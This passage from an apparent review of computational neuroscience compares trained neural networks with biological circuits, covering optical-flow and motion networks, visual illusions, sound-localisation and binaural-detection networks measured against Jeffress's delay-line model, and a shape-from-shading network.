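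Rideaux and Welchman then tested eight people. Lowering a grating's contrast made it appear slower. Randomly varying its speed made people's judgements even less certain but did not make the grating appear significantly slower. If people relied on an expectation of slow movement whenever they were uncertain, the fluctuating grating should have looked slower too. The sample is small, but the two conditions differed significantly, so the evidence does not rest on a null result alone.

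### Fitting Gabor filters to an optical-flow network

MotionNet is a simple network built to study the brain. *How Do Neural Networks Estimate Optical Flow?* (de Jong, Paredes-Valles and de Croon, 2022) instead applies a method from physiology to FlowNetS, a network that other researchers designed in 2015 for computer vision. FlowNetS estimates motion at every point from two consecutive images. Its first half compresses the images, and its second half expands the result into a detailed map of motion. It was trained on about 22,000 pairs of images in which chairs shift, turn and change size in front of photographs.

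De Jong and colleagues retrained the network with small changes that made its units easier to interpret. They concentrated on the 1,024 filters in the deepest layer of the first half, because the network calculates its first rough motion estimate directly from them. The model they fitted to each filter was a Gabor filter with a window in time as well as space:

$$g(x,y,t)=\exp\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x'^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{y'^2}{\sigma_y^2}+\frac{t^2}{\sigma_t^2}\right)\right]\cos\big(2\pi(Fx'-ft)+\varphi\big)$$

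As in the earlier Gabor formula, $x'$ and $y'$ are coordinates rotated by the preferred orientation $\theta$. $F$ is the number of stripes per pixel and $f$ the number that pass per frame, so the preferred speed is $f/F$. The three values of $\sigma$ set the size of the window. The procedure had five steps:

1. Show the network drifting gratings with many combinations of $F$, $\theta$, $f$ and phase $\varphi$, and find the combination that drives the unit most strongly.
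2. Starting from that grating, vary $F$, $\theta$ and $f$ one at a time and record the unit's response.
3. Calculate the model's response to the same gratings as $r = \max(0,\,K(s*g)+b)$, where $s$ is the grating, $K$ is a gain and $b$ is an offset.
4. Adjust the three window sizes, $K$ and $b$ to minimise the sum of the squared differences between the model's responses and the unit's.
5. Divide this error by the square of the unit's strongest response, so that strong and weak units can be compared, and inspect the poorest fits for patterns.

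Of the 1,024 filters, 592 responded to at least one grating, and the model described most of these well. Their median bandwidth was 1.36 octaves for spatial frequency and 52 degrees for orientation, compared with 1.4 octaves and 65 degrees in the macaque's visual cortex. Among the filters that the model fit poorly, several responded to an edge whichever side was lighter, and a few had two separate preferred motions, which might help them detect one object passing in front of another.

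The model fitted the first two layers worst, with average errors of 4.71 and 3.37, compared with 1.42 to 1.67 in the deeper layers. Primates have Gabor-like receptive fields at the first stage of the cortex, so units with similar tuning appear at quite different stages in the network and the primate brain.

A more serious limitation of the gratings was that, by De Jong and colleagues' calculation, a filter for expanding motion would give the same bell-shaped responses in step 2 as a filter for straight motion. So they also tested the units with expanding and rotating waves. About 15% of the active units responded more strongly to expansion or contraction than to any drifting grating, and about 45% responded more strongly to rotation. The figure for rotation may be too high, because the outer parts of a rotating wave move very fast. Even so, a good Gabor fit does not establish what a unit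 responds to best.

De Jong and colleagues suggest looking for similar neurons in animals. Physiologists had already found macaque neurons that respond most strongly to expansion or rotation. These neurons are in an area that receives input from MT.

The study also didn't fit a competing model, such as a correlator, so it shows that Gabor filters describe the units well but not that they do so better than the alternatives. With only two input frames, the shape of the window in time can hardly be tested. De Jong and colleagues propose a hybrid network that would provide a stronger test. It would replace the learned filters with a fixed bank of Gabor filters and added detectors for expansion and rotation. If the hybrid estimated motion as accurately as the original, the description would capture what the rest of the network needs.

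### How FlowNetS handles the aperture problem

A network can avoid the aperture problem if its receptive fields are large enough to include the ends or corners of an object. De Jong and colleagues trained three versions of FlowNetS whose deepest units had receptive fields of 383, 255 and 191 pixels. They showed each version a bar moving diagonally and measured the error at the bar's centre, where a small window contains no useful information about movement along the bar.

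All three versions worked for small bars and failed for large ones, and those with larger receptive fields worked for larger bars. This is fairly direct evidence that receptive field size matters, although the versions with smaller fields also had fewer weights. The second half of the network slightly extended the range of bar sizes by spreading motion estimates from the bar's edges towards its centre. De Jong and colleagues compare this to perceptual filling-in, in which the mammalian visual system extends colour, texture or motion across a uniform area. The comparison applies to the result rather than the mechanism, since physiologists still disagree about how neurons fill in.

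### The Rotating Snakes illusion

Illusions are useful tests because optical-flow networks aren't trained to make the same mistakes as people. Rideaux and Welchman found that reverse-phi inverted the preferred directions of MotionNetxy's units, as it does in macaque neurons. But ordinary convolutional networks also reversed in Dhawan's tests, so reverse-phi does little to distinguish between motion detectors.

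Still images that appear to move are harder to reproduce. In the Rotating Snakes pattern, rings of repeated light and dark elements seem to turn, especially after a blink or a small eye movement. Eiji Watanabe and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained to predict the next frame of a video reproduced this illusion. Kobayashi and Watanabe (2021), in *Artificial Perception Meets Psychophysics, Revealing a Fundamental Law of Illusory Motion*, combined deep networks with experiments on people and proposed a law for how the pattern's colours produce the effect. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, tested such networks on pairs of neighbouring elements from the pattern and found that their illusory motion was inconsistent, which makes them an unreliable basis for explaining the human illusion.

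Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, tested ten motion models. They showed each model the pattern standing still, appearing suddenly, or jumping by 15 to 120 pixels to imitate an eye movement. In control images, they rearranged the elements so that people no longer see rotation. They scored each model by comparing its estimated motion $\mathbf{P}_i$ at every point with the rotation $\mathbf{R}_i$ that people report:

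$$\rho=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{P}_i\cdot\mathbf{R}_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i|\mathbf{P}_i|^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i|\mathbf{R}_i|^2}}$$

A score of 1 means rotation in the human direction, and −1 means the opposite. The score doesn't measure the strength of the rotation, so a model that signals very faint rotation can score as high as one that signals strong rotation.

Nine of the ten models could detect real rotation, but most scored close to zero on the illusion. When the image jumped, they mainly detected the jump. The exception was a model of human motion perception that Zitang Sun and colleagues published in 2025, which Rosario and colleagues call Dual. Its scores were clearly positive for grey and blue-yellow patterns after small jumps, and near zero for the matching control images. For red-green patterns, it often signalled rotation in the wrong direction. Even its best results were patchy, while people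 see smooth rotation. Sun also co-wrote the comparison, although the researchers confirmed the ranking on a separate set of images with existing human reports.

### Learned and built-in motion energy

Dual has two channels. The first uses built-in Gabor filters to measure motion energy from brightness. The second passes colour images through five learned convolutional layers before applying trainable Gabor filters, so it can detect moving features that a simple comparison of brightness would miss. Later layers combine the two channels' signals from across the image in six repeated steps.

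The built-in filters alone did not produce the illusion. Rosario and colleagues found almost no rotation when they read out motion from the first channel, even after the repeated steps. When they removed either channel and retrained the network, it matched people much less closely, though every version still detected real rotation. They also retrained ME-Attention, a similar model without the second channel, on Dual's data, and it matched people less well. Leaving out two kinds of training sequence, one with untextured objects and one with shiny or transparent materials, largely removed the illusion.

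Rosario and colleagues conclude that existing explanations of the illusion, which rely mostly on simple motion detectors, may be incomplete. But some of those explanations assume that neurons respond with different delays to different contrasts. The Gabor filters in Dual's first channel have the same timing at every contrast, so the channel's failure is not evidence against those explanations.

Built-in motion energy was more successful with the Ouchi illusion, in which the centre of a still pattern seems to slide against its surround. Dual and ME-Attention both separated the centre from the surround, but RAFT, a standard optical-flow network, did not. RAFT compares learned features between two frames, whereas motion energy filters work on the pixels over several frames. This difference also matters outside illusions. Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge (2024), in *Object segmentation from common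 fate*, found that a network with motion energy filters could pick out objects made only of moving random dots without training on such images.

MotionNet's learned filters resemble those in the motion energy model, but its units do not square their outputs or add them in pairs. Each unit simply sets negative values to zero, so its response rises and falls as a grating drifts past. A later unit could largely remove this fluctuation by adding the outputs of four such units whose filters are a quarter of a cycle apart. The sum is $|\sin\alpha|+|\cos\alpha|$, where $\alpha$ is the grating's position in its cycle, and it varies only between 1 and 1.41. Training can therefore arrive at roughly the same computation without squaring.

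MotionNet matches human biases more closely than the motion energy models do because it learned how contrast and speed are related in photographs. Rideaux and Welchman point out that the original motion energy model is far too sensitive to contrast, while later versions that correct for contrast lose the biases altogether.

DorsalNet, which was trained to estimate an observer's own movement from simulated drone footage, predicted the responses of MT neurons better than earlier models had, but gave only noisy motion estimates for the Rotating Snakes illusion. In *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing*, Vafaii, Yates and Butts (2023) then doubled DorsalNet's accuracy on these neurons with a network that learned, without labels, to compress simulated patterns of optic flow. Its success depended on both its layered design and the movements in its training data. Its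 input was already a map of motion, so it doesn't explain how neurons detect motion in the first place.

### What depends on the fly's layout

Direction-selective filters, reversed responses to reverse-phi, and suppression by motion in other directions appear in networks both with and without the fly's anatomy. MotionNet's output units are suppressed in this way, as MT neurons are, and so are Mano and colleagues' more elaborate units. All three features are therefore weak evidence that a network shares the fly's circuit.

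Only networks whose designers supplied part of the fly's layout have developed its more specific features, such as a fast central input between two slow ones and separate detectors for light and dark edges. The fly has only four preferred directions, whereas MotionNet's units also covered diagonal directions. FlowNetS could not have developed the fly's timing because its input is only two frames, which is too few for fast and slow filters to differ.

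These networks also differ in their tasks, training images and number of units, so the comparison is not controlled. Mano and colleagues' network had two pairs of units, whereas MotionNet had 128 filters. Training MotionNet with only four filters would show whether the division into light and dark edges requires the fly's layout or just a small number of units.

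## Networks trained to locate sounds

Researchers can compare a motion-detecting network with one well-mapped circuit in the fly. They can compare a sound-locating network with more than one circuit, because owls and mammals seem to represent the interaural time difference (ITD) differently. A network could therefore resemble Jeffress's row of delay lines and coincidence detectors without resembling the human brain.

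### Owls, gerbils and the Jeffress model

A neuron's best delay is the interaural time difference (ITD) at which it responds most strongly. If the brain reads direction from the most active neuron in a row, as Jeffress's model suggests, the neurons' best delays should cover the ITDs that the animal's head can produce. Goodman and colleagues describe this model as successful in barn owls. The owl's midbrain also contains neurons that each prefer sounds from one part of space, and these are tuned to frequency as well as delay. Cazettes, Fischer and Pena (2014), in *Spatial cue reliability drives frequency tuning in the barn Owl's midbrain*, found that these neurons prefer the frequencies at which timing is the most reliable guide to their preferred location.

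Mammals fit the model less well. *Spiking Neural Network Models of Interaural Time Difference Extraction* (Ghosh, Habashy and colleagues, 2025) reviews two experiments on the medial superior olive, the brainstem nucleus where mammals compare arrival times. In 2002 Antje Brand and colleagues recorded from 20 neurons in gerbils, and all of them responded most when the sound reached the opposite ear first. A gerbil's head produces differences in arrival time of up to about 120 microseconds, but some of the neurons responded most to longer differences. Such neurons would have no function in a code that relies on the most active neuron.

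In 2008 Michael Pecka and colleagues blocked inhibition in this nucleus with strychnine, and the best delays moved to zero. Jeffress's model has no inhibition, so it can't explain this result. Physiologists still disagree about how inhibition shifts the best delay.

The main alternative is a summation code, in which the brain compares the total activity of two broadly tuned populations, one on each side. Recordings from the auditory cortex fit this idea. *Location Coding by Opponent Neural Populations in the Auditory Cortex* (Stecker, Harrington and Middlebrooks, 2005) reports that most neurons respond most strongly to sounds far to the left or right, even though listeners judge direction best near the middle. These findings are compatible if the brain uses the slopes of the tuning curves, which are steepest near the middle, rather than the peaks. *A Population Rate Code of Auditory Space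 in the Human Cortex* reports that human brain responses measured from outside the head also fit a summation code.

Quiet sounds also help distinguish the two codes. Turning down the volume should not change which neuron in a row is most active, but it could shrink the difference in firing between two populations. Ihlefeld, Alamatsaz and Shapley (2019), in *Population rate-coding predicts correctly that human sound localization depends on sound intensity*, found that people hear softer sounds as closer to the middle, which favours the summation code.

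Goodman and colleagues argue that summing throws away too much information. They simulated up to 480 neurons with best delays based on measurements from guinea pigs or cats, and tried several ways of estimating the ITD from their activity. One compared the totals for the two sides. Another compared the whole pattern of activity $\mathbf{r}$ with a stored average pattern $\mathbf{w}$ for each ITD, and chose the ITD with the highest similarity:

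$$s=\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{w}}{|\mathbf{r}|\,|\mathbf{w}|}$$

For noise with a wide range of frequencies, the error from pattern matching was about half that from summation with the guinea pig neurons, and the advantage of pattern matching was larger with the cat neurons. Pattern matching can also explain why damage to one side of the midbrain impairs localisation only on the opposite side. Summation has trouble explaining this because it needs the totals from both sides of the brain. But Goodman and colleagues set every simulated neuron's delay and made it work as a cross-correlator, so their results concern how the brain might interpret the activity of such neurons, not how the neurons get their tuning.

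### The best code depends on the head and the frequency

In *Optimal neural population coding of an auditory spatial cue*, Harper and McAlpine (2004) proposed that each species represents as accurately as possible the interaural time differences it naturally encounters. They argued that this principle explains why species use different codes.

A simplified neuron shows why head size and frequency matter. Suppose its response to a tone of frequency $f$ is

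$$r=\tfrac12\big[1+\cos\big(2\pi f(\text{ITD}-d)\big)\big]$$

where $d$ is its best delay. The table compares a neuron whose best delay is zero with one whose best delay is a quarter of the tone's cycle.

| Head and tone | ITD (µs) | Response with $d$ = 0 | Response with $d$ = a quarter cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small head, 500 Hz | −120 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Small head, 500 Hz | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Small head, 500 Hz | +120 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
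| Large head, 1,000 Hz | +100 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Large head, 1,000 Hz | +400 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

For the small head, the response of the neuron with a best delay of zero hardly changes as a sound moves from one side to the other, so it can't be used to distinguish left from right. The other neuron's response more than doubles, although its best delay of 500 microseconds is far outside the natural range. Two populations of neurons like this second one, one for each side, would work well for locating sounds.

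For the large head, the quarter-cycle neuron responds identically to two different directions. Its mirror image on the other side of the brain gives 0.21 for both, so comparing the two sides doesn't help. The neuron with a best delay of zero does distinguish them, which is why a larger head or a higher frequency requires a range of best delays. Goodman and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their simulations at 1,300 hertz, where ITDs of 100 and 300 microseconds could produce the same difference between the two sides.

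The theory implies that a single species might use both codes at different frequencies. Harper, Scott and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency*, report different representations at different frequencies within a species, based on recordings from macaques, cats, guinea pigs, gerbils and kangaroo rats. Grothe and Pecka (2014), in *The natural history of sound localization in mammals*, put more weight on inhibition and note that best delays depend on sound frequency in many species, regardless of head size.

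If Harper and McAlpine are right, the head size and sound frequencies in a network's training data should affect which animal's circuit it resembles. A network trained on low tones as heard by a gerbil would be unlikely to develop Jeffress's row of neurons tuned to evenly spaced time differences between the ears.

### A simulated listener in simulated rooms

Francl and McDermott (2022), in *Deep neural network models of sound localization*, trained networks to locate sounds in a virtual world. According to their 2020 preprint, they took recordings of everyday sounds such as voices, machines and running water, and calculated how each would reach the ears of a mannequin in one of five virtual rooms, including echoes from the walls and filtering by the mannequin's head, torso and outer ears. They then added background noise from several other directions.

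A simulated inner ear split each signal into 36 frequency bands and removed fine timing above 4,000 hertz, to imitate the limits of the auditory nerve. The network then had to choose one of 504 directions, spaced 5 degrees apart horizontally and 10 degrees apart vertically.

Most standard network designs are for images, whose two dimensions are interchangeable, unlike time and frequency. Relevant details in the sound could also be tiny, since a 400-microsecond difference in arrival time between the ears shifted one ear's input by only six samples. Francl and McDermott therefore generated 1,500 random designs, trained each one briefly, and fully trained the ten most accurate. On new sounds, the best networks had an average horizontal error of 4.4 degrees, not counting confusions between front and back. They were about as accurate as people on recordings made with a mannequin in a real conference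 room.

Francl and McDermott then ran classic listening experiments on the networks, using artificial tones and clicks that were absent from their training. The networks qualitatively reproduced a wide range of human results. To find out why, the researchers trained new networks without echoes, without background noise, or with short bursts of noise instead of natural sounds. The table lists the human-like results that each change disturbed most.

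| Effect in people | Change in training that disturbed it most |
|---|---|
| When two clicks come in quick succession, listeners hear one sound at the position of the first (the precedence effect) | no echoes |
| Timing differences shift the apparent position of low-pitched sounds much more than that of high-pitched ones | no echoes |
| Sounds with a wider range of frequencies are easier to locate | no background noise |
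| Listening through someone else's ears impairs judgements of height but hardly affects horizontal direction | no natural sounds |

Training without echoes eliminated the precedence effect, while the other two changes had little influence on it. This strongly supports the idea that the effect is an adaptation to echoes, which arrive later than the direct sound and from misleading directions. Networks trained in each of the three altered worlds were also less accurate on the conference room recordings.

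These matches are all in behaviour. Francl and McDermott did not compare the networks' internal units with neurons and explicitly offer no hypothesis about circuits. Their networks might use something like coincidence detection, a comparison of two populations of units, or a method that no animal uses. Part of the match may also come from the simulated ear, because a network cannot use fine timing above 4,000 hertz if the simulated ear has removed it.

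Smaller networks are easier to inspect. In *Opening the Black Box of Binaural Neural Networks*, Tichter, van Wanrooij and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 100 hidden units to locate noise from its frequency spectrum at each ear. The input contained no timing, so the networks could not use interaural time differences (ITDs). In the smallest network, each hidden unit learned to take excitation from one ear and inhibition from the other. Neurons in the lateral superior olive, which compare loudness at the two ears, receive the same combination. Networks with more hidden units depended less on overall loudness and developed sharper frequency tuning. The match with biology includes the signs of the connections as well as tuning, but the result comes from a short conference abstract and does not concern Jeffress's circuit.

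These networks all learned from labels giving exact sound directions, which animals do not receive. *Learning spatial hearing via innate mechanisms* instead describes a large network that learns from a small, noisy "teacher" circuit, which gives only coarse feedback. One version of the teacher is a model of the lateral superior olive that can do little more than distinguish left from right.

### Inside a network that detects tones in noise

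In *Inferring the basis of binaural detection with a modified autoencoder* (2023), researchers at the University of Nottingham examined the internal units of a network trained to detect sounds rather than locate them. Detection also depends on ITDs. People can hear a faint tone in noise more easily when the tone and the noise have different ITDs, and the advantage can reach 15 decibels at low frequencies.

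There are two competing explanations of how the brain uses both ears to detect a tone in noise. In the cross-correlation account, the brain multiplies the signals from the two ears at various delays, as Jeffress's coincidence detectors do. In the equalisation-cancellation account, the brain delays one ear's signal until its noise lines up with the noise in the other ear, then subtracts one signal from the other, which cancels most of the noise and leaves the tone.

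The cancellation account gives a formula for the advantage in decibels. When the noise lines up perfectly, it is

$$B=10\log_{10}\frac{k-\cos(2\pi f\varphi)}{k-1}$$

Here $f$ is the tone's frequency, $\varphi$ is the difference between the ITDs of the tone and the noise, and $k$ represents random errors inside the auditory system. For a 500-hertz tone, the standard values make $k$ about 1.185. The advantage is then zero if the tone and the noise have the same ITD, and 10.7 decibels if their ITDs differ by half a cycle of the tone, or 1,000 microseconds.

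The Nottingham researchers used this theory to calculate how often a person would detect a 500-hertz tone in a given noise, and trained networks to predict that rate from the sound waves at the two ears. The calculated rates fit human judgements well, so the networks imitated human behaviour. The researchers did not fit the networks to recordings from neurons.

Each network passed 400 samples of sound from each ear through two layers of 100 units, a narrow layer of 10, and two more layers of 100. The researchers trained 60 networks on a million examples, varying how strongly training favoured a simple code in the narrow layer. They focused on the most accurate network, whose predicted detection rates had a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. It generalised to tones and noise that were half a cycle out of step between the ears, which were absent from its training data. With the noise in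 step and the tone out of step, its advantage was 10.1 decibels.

In this network, 63 of the 100 units in the first layer and all 100 in the second were tuned to the interaural time difference (ITD). The researchers described the tuning curves with a Gabor function of ITD rather than position. The units' best delays were spread widely, both within and beyond the range that a human head produces, so the network did not develop a row of units that covers only natural ITDs.

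The researchers compared the second layer with a cross-correlator using four test sounds, in which the tone and the noise were each either in phase or out of phase between the ears. They correlated each unit's response with the output of a standard cross-correlation model at the same delay.

| Comparison with the cross-correlator | Correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| After averaging units with similar best delays | 0.91 | 83% |
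| Without averaging | 0.36 | 13% |

The layer as a whole therefore behaves much like a cross-correlator, but a single unit resembles one only loosely. Among all 60 networks, those that better predicted human performance were also more similar to a cross-correlator.

The narrow layer provided further evidence. In the auditory cortex of guinea pigs, the total response falls when the noise is in step and the tone is moved out of step. It rises when the noise is out of step and the tone is moved into step. The responses of all six active units in the narrow layer also changed in opposite directions in the two cases. The researchers argue that cancellation should not produce this reversal, since the tone becomes easier to hear in both cases. However, the direction of the change varied between units, and responses on individual trials overlapped heavily.

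The network has no units that multiply, but a unit that adds the two ears' signals can still be sensitive to their correlation. Suppose the signals $l$ and $r$ that reach a unit are random noise, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\rho$ is their correlation at the delay the unit compares. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(l+r)=2\sigma^2(1+\rho),\qquad \operatorname{Var}(l-r)=2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

The sum has a variance of $4\sigma^2$ if the signals match and $2\sigma^2$ if they are unrelated. The units' nonlinear function flattens negative totals, so larger swings raise the average output, and the unit responds most when its delay matches the ITD. Closely related algebra links the motion energy model to the fly's correlator. A unit that subtracts the signals has the opposite tuning but depends on the same correlation, so adding and subtracting are harder to tell apart in such a network than the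 two theories of hearing suggest.

The network also did not need delay lines. It received 20 milliseconds of sound at once, so a unit could compare an early sample from one ear with a later sample from the other by giving weight to both. The network therefore resembles Jeffress's model in its tuning and approximate computation, but not in its wiring. The study does not report removing the tuned units to test whether detection depended on them.

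### Sound types and maps of space

Two studies of networks trained only to report location are relevant to the auditory cortex rather than the brainstem. In *Deep neural network model of sound localization replicates “what” and “where” representations*, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a network on six types of sound from 394 locations at three volumes. Responses in its middle layer formed six clusters, one for each type of sound, even though the training never rewarded telling the types apart. The responses didn't cluster by volume.

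A network trained to locate sounds may have to take sound type into account, because a sound's frequencies determine which location cues are useful. The clusters also show why inferring a unit's purpose from its tuning can be misleading. A researcher who found such clusters in an animal might conclude that the area's function was to identify sounds.

In the last layer, responses to neighbouring locations formed patches and occasionally a map, but the map did not make the network more accurate. *What and where manifolds emerge and align with perception* (Chen, Yang and Wang, 2026) reports that forming a map was associated with lower accuracy in both networks and human listeners. Its maps are regular arrangements of activity patterns, not rows of cells in tissue, so the findings do not directly test Jeffress's anatomical proposal. They do suggest that accurate localisation doesn't require an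 orderly map of space.

In *The Opponent Channel Population Code of Sound Location Is an Efficient Representation*, Młynarski (2015) recorded natural sounds with two microphones, one for each ear. He trained a layered version of sparse coding on the recordings, without location labels or a localisation task. He argues that the broad tuning of neurons in the mammalian auditory cortex follows from efficient coding of these sounds, much as Olshausen and Field argued for simple cells. The trained model again resembles these neurons rather than Jeffress's row.

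### Delays in spiking networks

Spiking units are a more natural place to look for coincidence detectors. A spiking unit sums incoming pulses while the total steadily leaks away, and it sends out a pulse when the total reaches a threshold. Two pulses that arrive together can reach the threshold when the same two pulses arriving further apart would not.

Engineers have built Jeffress's circuit from such units. *Real-time processing of analog signals on accelerated neuromorphic hardware* (2026) describes a chip on which signals from two inputs travel along chains of electronic neurons that each add a short delay. Another neuron fires when the delays cancel the timing difference between the inputs. *Multi-Tones' Phase Coding (MTPC) of Interaural Time Difference by Spiking Neural Network* (2020) also starts from Jeffress's model, in an extended form. These systems show that the circuit can work,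 but their designers built it in, so neither is a case of convergence.

Real sounds make the design harder to use. *Spike-Timing-Based Computation in Sound Localization* points out that neurons fire earlier when a sound is louder. Sound usually reaches the nearer ear both earlier and louder, so the level difference disturbs the timing that the coincidence detectors rely on.

Ghosh and colleagues asked what solution a spiking network would learn if they did not specify one in advance. The 31 researchers in their open project shared code and results online. The basic network received a 50-hertz pure tone and was trained to estimate the phase difference between the ears. It had 100 input units for each ear, 8 hidden spiking units and 12 output units, one for each range of phase differences. The researchers gave the input units fixed delays of up to a quarter of a cycle. Training adjusted only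 the weights, so the network could learn only which of these delays to use.

The network learned the task with an average error of about 2.6 degrees of phase. It became more accurate when the researchers shortened how long the hidden units retained a trace of each pulse. This initially suggested that the units were detecting coincidences, since pulses must arrive closer together for a unit with a shorter memory to combine them.

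Closer analysis showed that each hidden unit fired at a high rate for most phase differences and less at one "least preferred" difference, where a coincidence detector would have a peak. The output units did have peaks, because each combined broad excitation from the hidden units with narrowly tuned inhibition. A six-parameter description reproduced the network's behaviour well and resembled equalisation-cancellation more than Jeffress's model.

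Simple sine waves show how subtraction produces a dip. If $\Delta$ is the phase difference that remains after the delays, the size of the combined wave is

$$\text{subtracting: } 2\left|\sin\frac{\Delta}{2}\right|\qquad\qquad\text{adding: } 2\left|\cos\frac{\Delta}{2}\right|$$

When $\Delta$ rises from 0 to 90 degrees, the difference grows from 0 to 1.41, but the sum shrinks only from 2 to 1.41. Subtraction therefore gives a much clearer signal near the match. This may partly explain why training favoured it, although Ghosh and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

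The researchers explained why the network could not have used precise spike timing, a limitation they realised late in the project. Its input spikes were random, with a probability that rose and fell with the sound wave, so the exact time of a single spike carried no information beyond that probability. The network also had only one layer of spiking units. A version of the model that ignored individual spikes and used only their changing rate predicted the hidden units' responses very well.

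The absence of coincidence detectors is therefore weak evidence about what a more realistic network would learn. The task was also unnatural because a quarter of a cycle at 50 hertz lasts 5,000 microseconds, nearly eight times the largest ITD that a human head produces.

When the researchers required all the input units to be excitatory, the network appeared to find a solution more like Jeffress's model. In a related experiment, the same restriction made the networks significantly less accurate, while making all the hidden units excitatory did not reduce accuracy. On this task, networks seem to settle on the Jeffress-like solution when they cannot use a better one.

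### When training can set the delays

Jeffress's circuit needs a range of delays, and Ghosh and colleagues tried two ways of learning them. Delays are hard to learn by gradient descent because a computer simulates time in discrete steps, and a spike cannot move by a fraction of a step. Both methods solve this by interpolating between neighbouring steps.

In the simpler method, training adjusted only the delays. The delay for one ear stayed fixed, and each of 36 output units learned its own delay for the other ear. The output was

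$$v_i=-\sum_t\big(u_{1i}(t)-u_{2i}(t)\big)^2$$

where $u_{1i}$ and $u_{2i}$ are the smoothed signals from the two ears at output unit $i$. The output is highest when the signals are identical. After training, the delays formed an orderly series across the output units, each suited to a different phase difference.

This series of learned delays is the closest that any of these networks came to Jeffress's row. But the researchers had built in the comparison between the ears, and the training labels had assigned each output unit its direction. That left almost no way to do the task except by learning matching delays. The network was also inaccurate. It chose correctly among 36 categories 11.8% of the time (chance was 2.8%), and its average error was 19.1 degrees.

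The second method trained delays and weights together, in a network with a hidden layer. Its average error was only 4.2 degrees, although its output had 12 categories instead of 36. The researchers plotted the connections to five randomly chosen hidden units and found excitation and inhibition at different combinations of input and delay. A Jeffress detector would have only excitation, from one well-chosen delay for each ear. The plots don't establish what these units compute, and Ghosh and colleagues did not report the kind of tuning analysis that revealed the inverted units in the basic network.

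In 2001, Richard Kempter and colleagues simulated the development of the owl's laminar nucleus, where signals from the two ears meet. Maps of interaural time difference (ITD) emerged from a learning rule based on spike timing, combined with the spread of learning along the incoming axons. The model was built to explain the owl, and it used a biological learning rule rather than training on a localisation task. It is therefore evidence about how such a circuit could develop, not an example of a general-purpose network arriving at it independently.

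Ghosh and colleagues also built a circuit without delay lines. It imitated a mammal's brainstem with more than 170,000 units and no learned parameters. The researchers gave four units in the model's medial superior olive different synaptic time constants, which control how quickly the effect of a spike fades. This was enough to make the units prefer sounds at 15, 30, 45 and 90 degrees. When the researchers removed inhibition, all four preferences moved to straight ahead, as the best delays had in the strychnine experiment. The model shows only that synaptic timing could substitute for delay lines in mammals.

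### How much of Jeffress's circuit came from training

Jeffress's circuit has a range of delays, coincidence detectors that compare signals from the two ears, and a code in which each neuron represents one interaural time difference (ITD). In the trained networks, these parts had different origins.

| Network | Delays | Comparison between the ears | Tuning to ITD or phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottingham detection network | available in the input | learned, like cross-correlation on average | learned, with peaks inside and outside the natural range |
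| Basic spiking network | supplied, then selected by training | learned, like cancellation | learned, with dips in the hidden layer |
| Spiking network with excitatory inputs | supplied, then selected by training | learned, apparently closer to coincidence detection | apparently closer to Jeffress's model |
| Network that learned only delays | learned | built in | assigned by the labels |
| Network that learned delays and weights | learned | learned, but not identified | not established in the hidden layer |

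The evidence supports the claim that networks trained on tasks involving two ears can develop units tuned to interaural time differences whose combined behaviour is close to cross-correlation, but not that training rediscovered Jeffress's circuit. None of these networks has been shown to learn the delays, the coincidence detectors and the code together. Delay lines do not explain how the basic spiking network works, even though its output units have the expected peaks.

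Ghosh and colleagues suggest repeating the work with more realistic input spikes or several spiking layers, which would at least allow a network to use coincidences. A further test, based on Harper and McAlpine's theory, would be to train such networks with learnable delays on natural sounds, once with a gerbil-sized head and once with a human-sized one. If both networks code ITDs as accurately as possible, low frequencies and a small head should produce two broad populations, while higher frequencies and a large head should produce a spread of best delays.

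## When matching tuning is weak evidence: shading networks and grid cells

In the networks trained on sound, a unit's tuning to interaural time differences did not show which mechanism produced that tuning. Tuning can be an equally poor guide to a unit's function. A small 1988 network is a simple example, and the long dispute about grid cells, which are neurons in the brain's navigation system, is a more complicated one.

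### Curvature from shading

The brightness of a smooth object changes gradually across its surface, and people can judge its shape from this shading. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a network to judge shape from shading in images of simple curved surfaces. Its 122 input units had round receptive fields like those of the retina, half with ON centres and half with OFF centres. These input units fed 27 hidden units, which fed 24 output units. Each output unit stood for a certain orientation and amount of curvature, and the network's answer was the pattern of activity across all 24.

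The surfaces in the training images were smooth, so there were no edges or bars to detect. After training, many hidden units nonetheless had receptive fields with elongated excitatory and inhibitory strips, much like those of simple cells. Physiologists commonly regarded simple cells as edge or bar detectors, and nobody had associated them with shading. Anyone who tested the hidden units with bars of light, as Hubel and Wiesel tested neurons, would probably have called them bar detectors too.

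The three-by-three filter from the first section can show how a "bar detector" might measure shading. Suppose a matt surface curves from left to right, like an upright pillar, and the light comes from straight ahead. Its brightness at a distance $x$ from the middle is

$$I(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2x^2}}$$

where $k$ is the curvature. If $k$ is 0.4, the brightness is 1 in the middle column and about 0.93 in the columns on either side. The filter, with its weights of −1, 2 and −1, gives a response of 0.43. With a curvature of 0.2 the response falls to 0.12, and turning the filter by 90 degrees reduces it to zero. The filter therefore signals both the direction and the amount of curvature, although nobody would see a bar in the image.

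The result is less surprising because the network was trained to output orientation. Still, Lehky and Sejnowski's network developed filters similar to those that other networks learned from photographs, and it did so without the edges that shaped those filters.

### Where a unit's output goes

Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that a neuron's function is difficult to deduce from its receptive field alone. One also has to know the connections it makes with later stages of processing, which they called its projective field. A hidden unit's incoming weights determine its response $a$, and so its tuning. Its outgoing weights determine how the network uses that response, because the unit contributes $v_m a$ to output $m$, where $v_m$ is the weight between them. In the shading network, some hidden units helped to indicate the orientation of the curvature, and others whether the surface was convex or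 concave.

Two units with identical incoming weights would respond the same way to every possible image, so no test of tuning could tell them apart. Yet one could excite an output that means "curved from left to right" while the other excites one that means "there is a vertical bar here".

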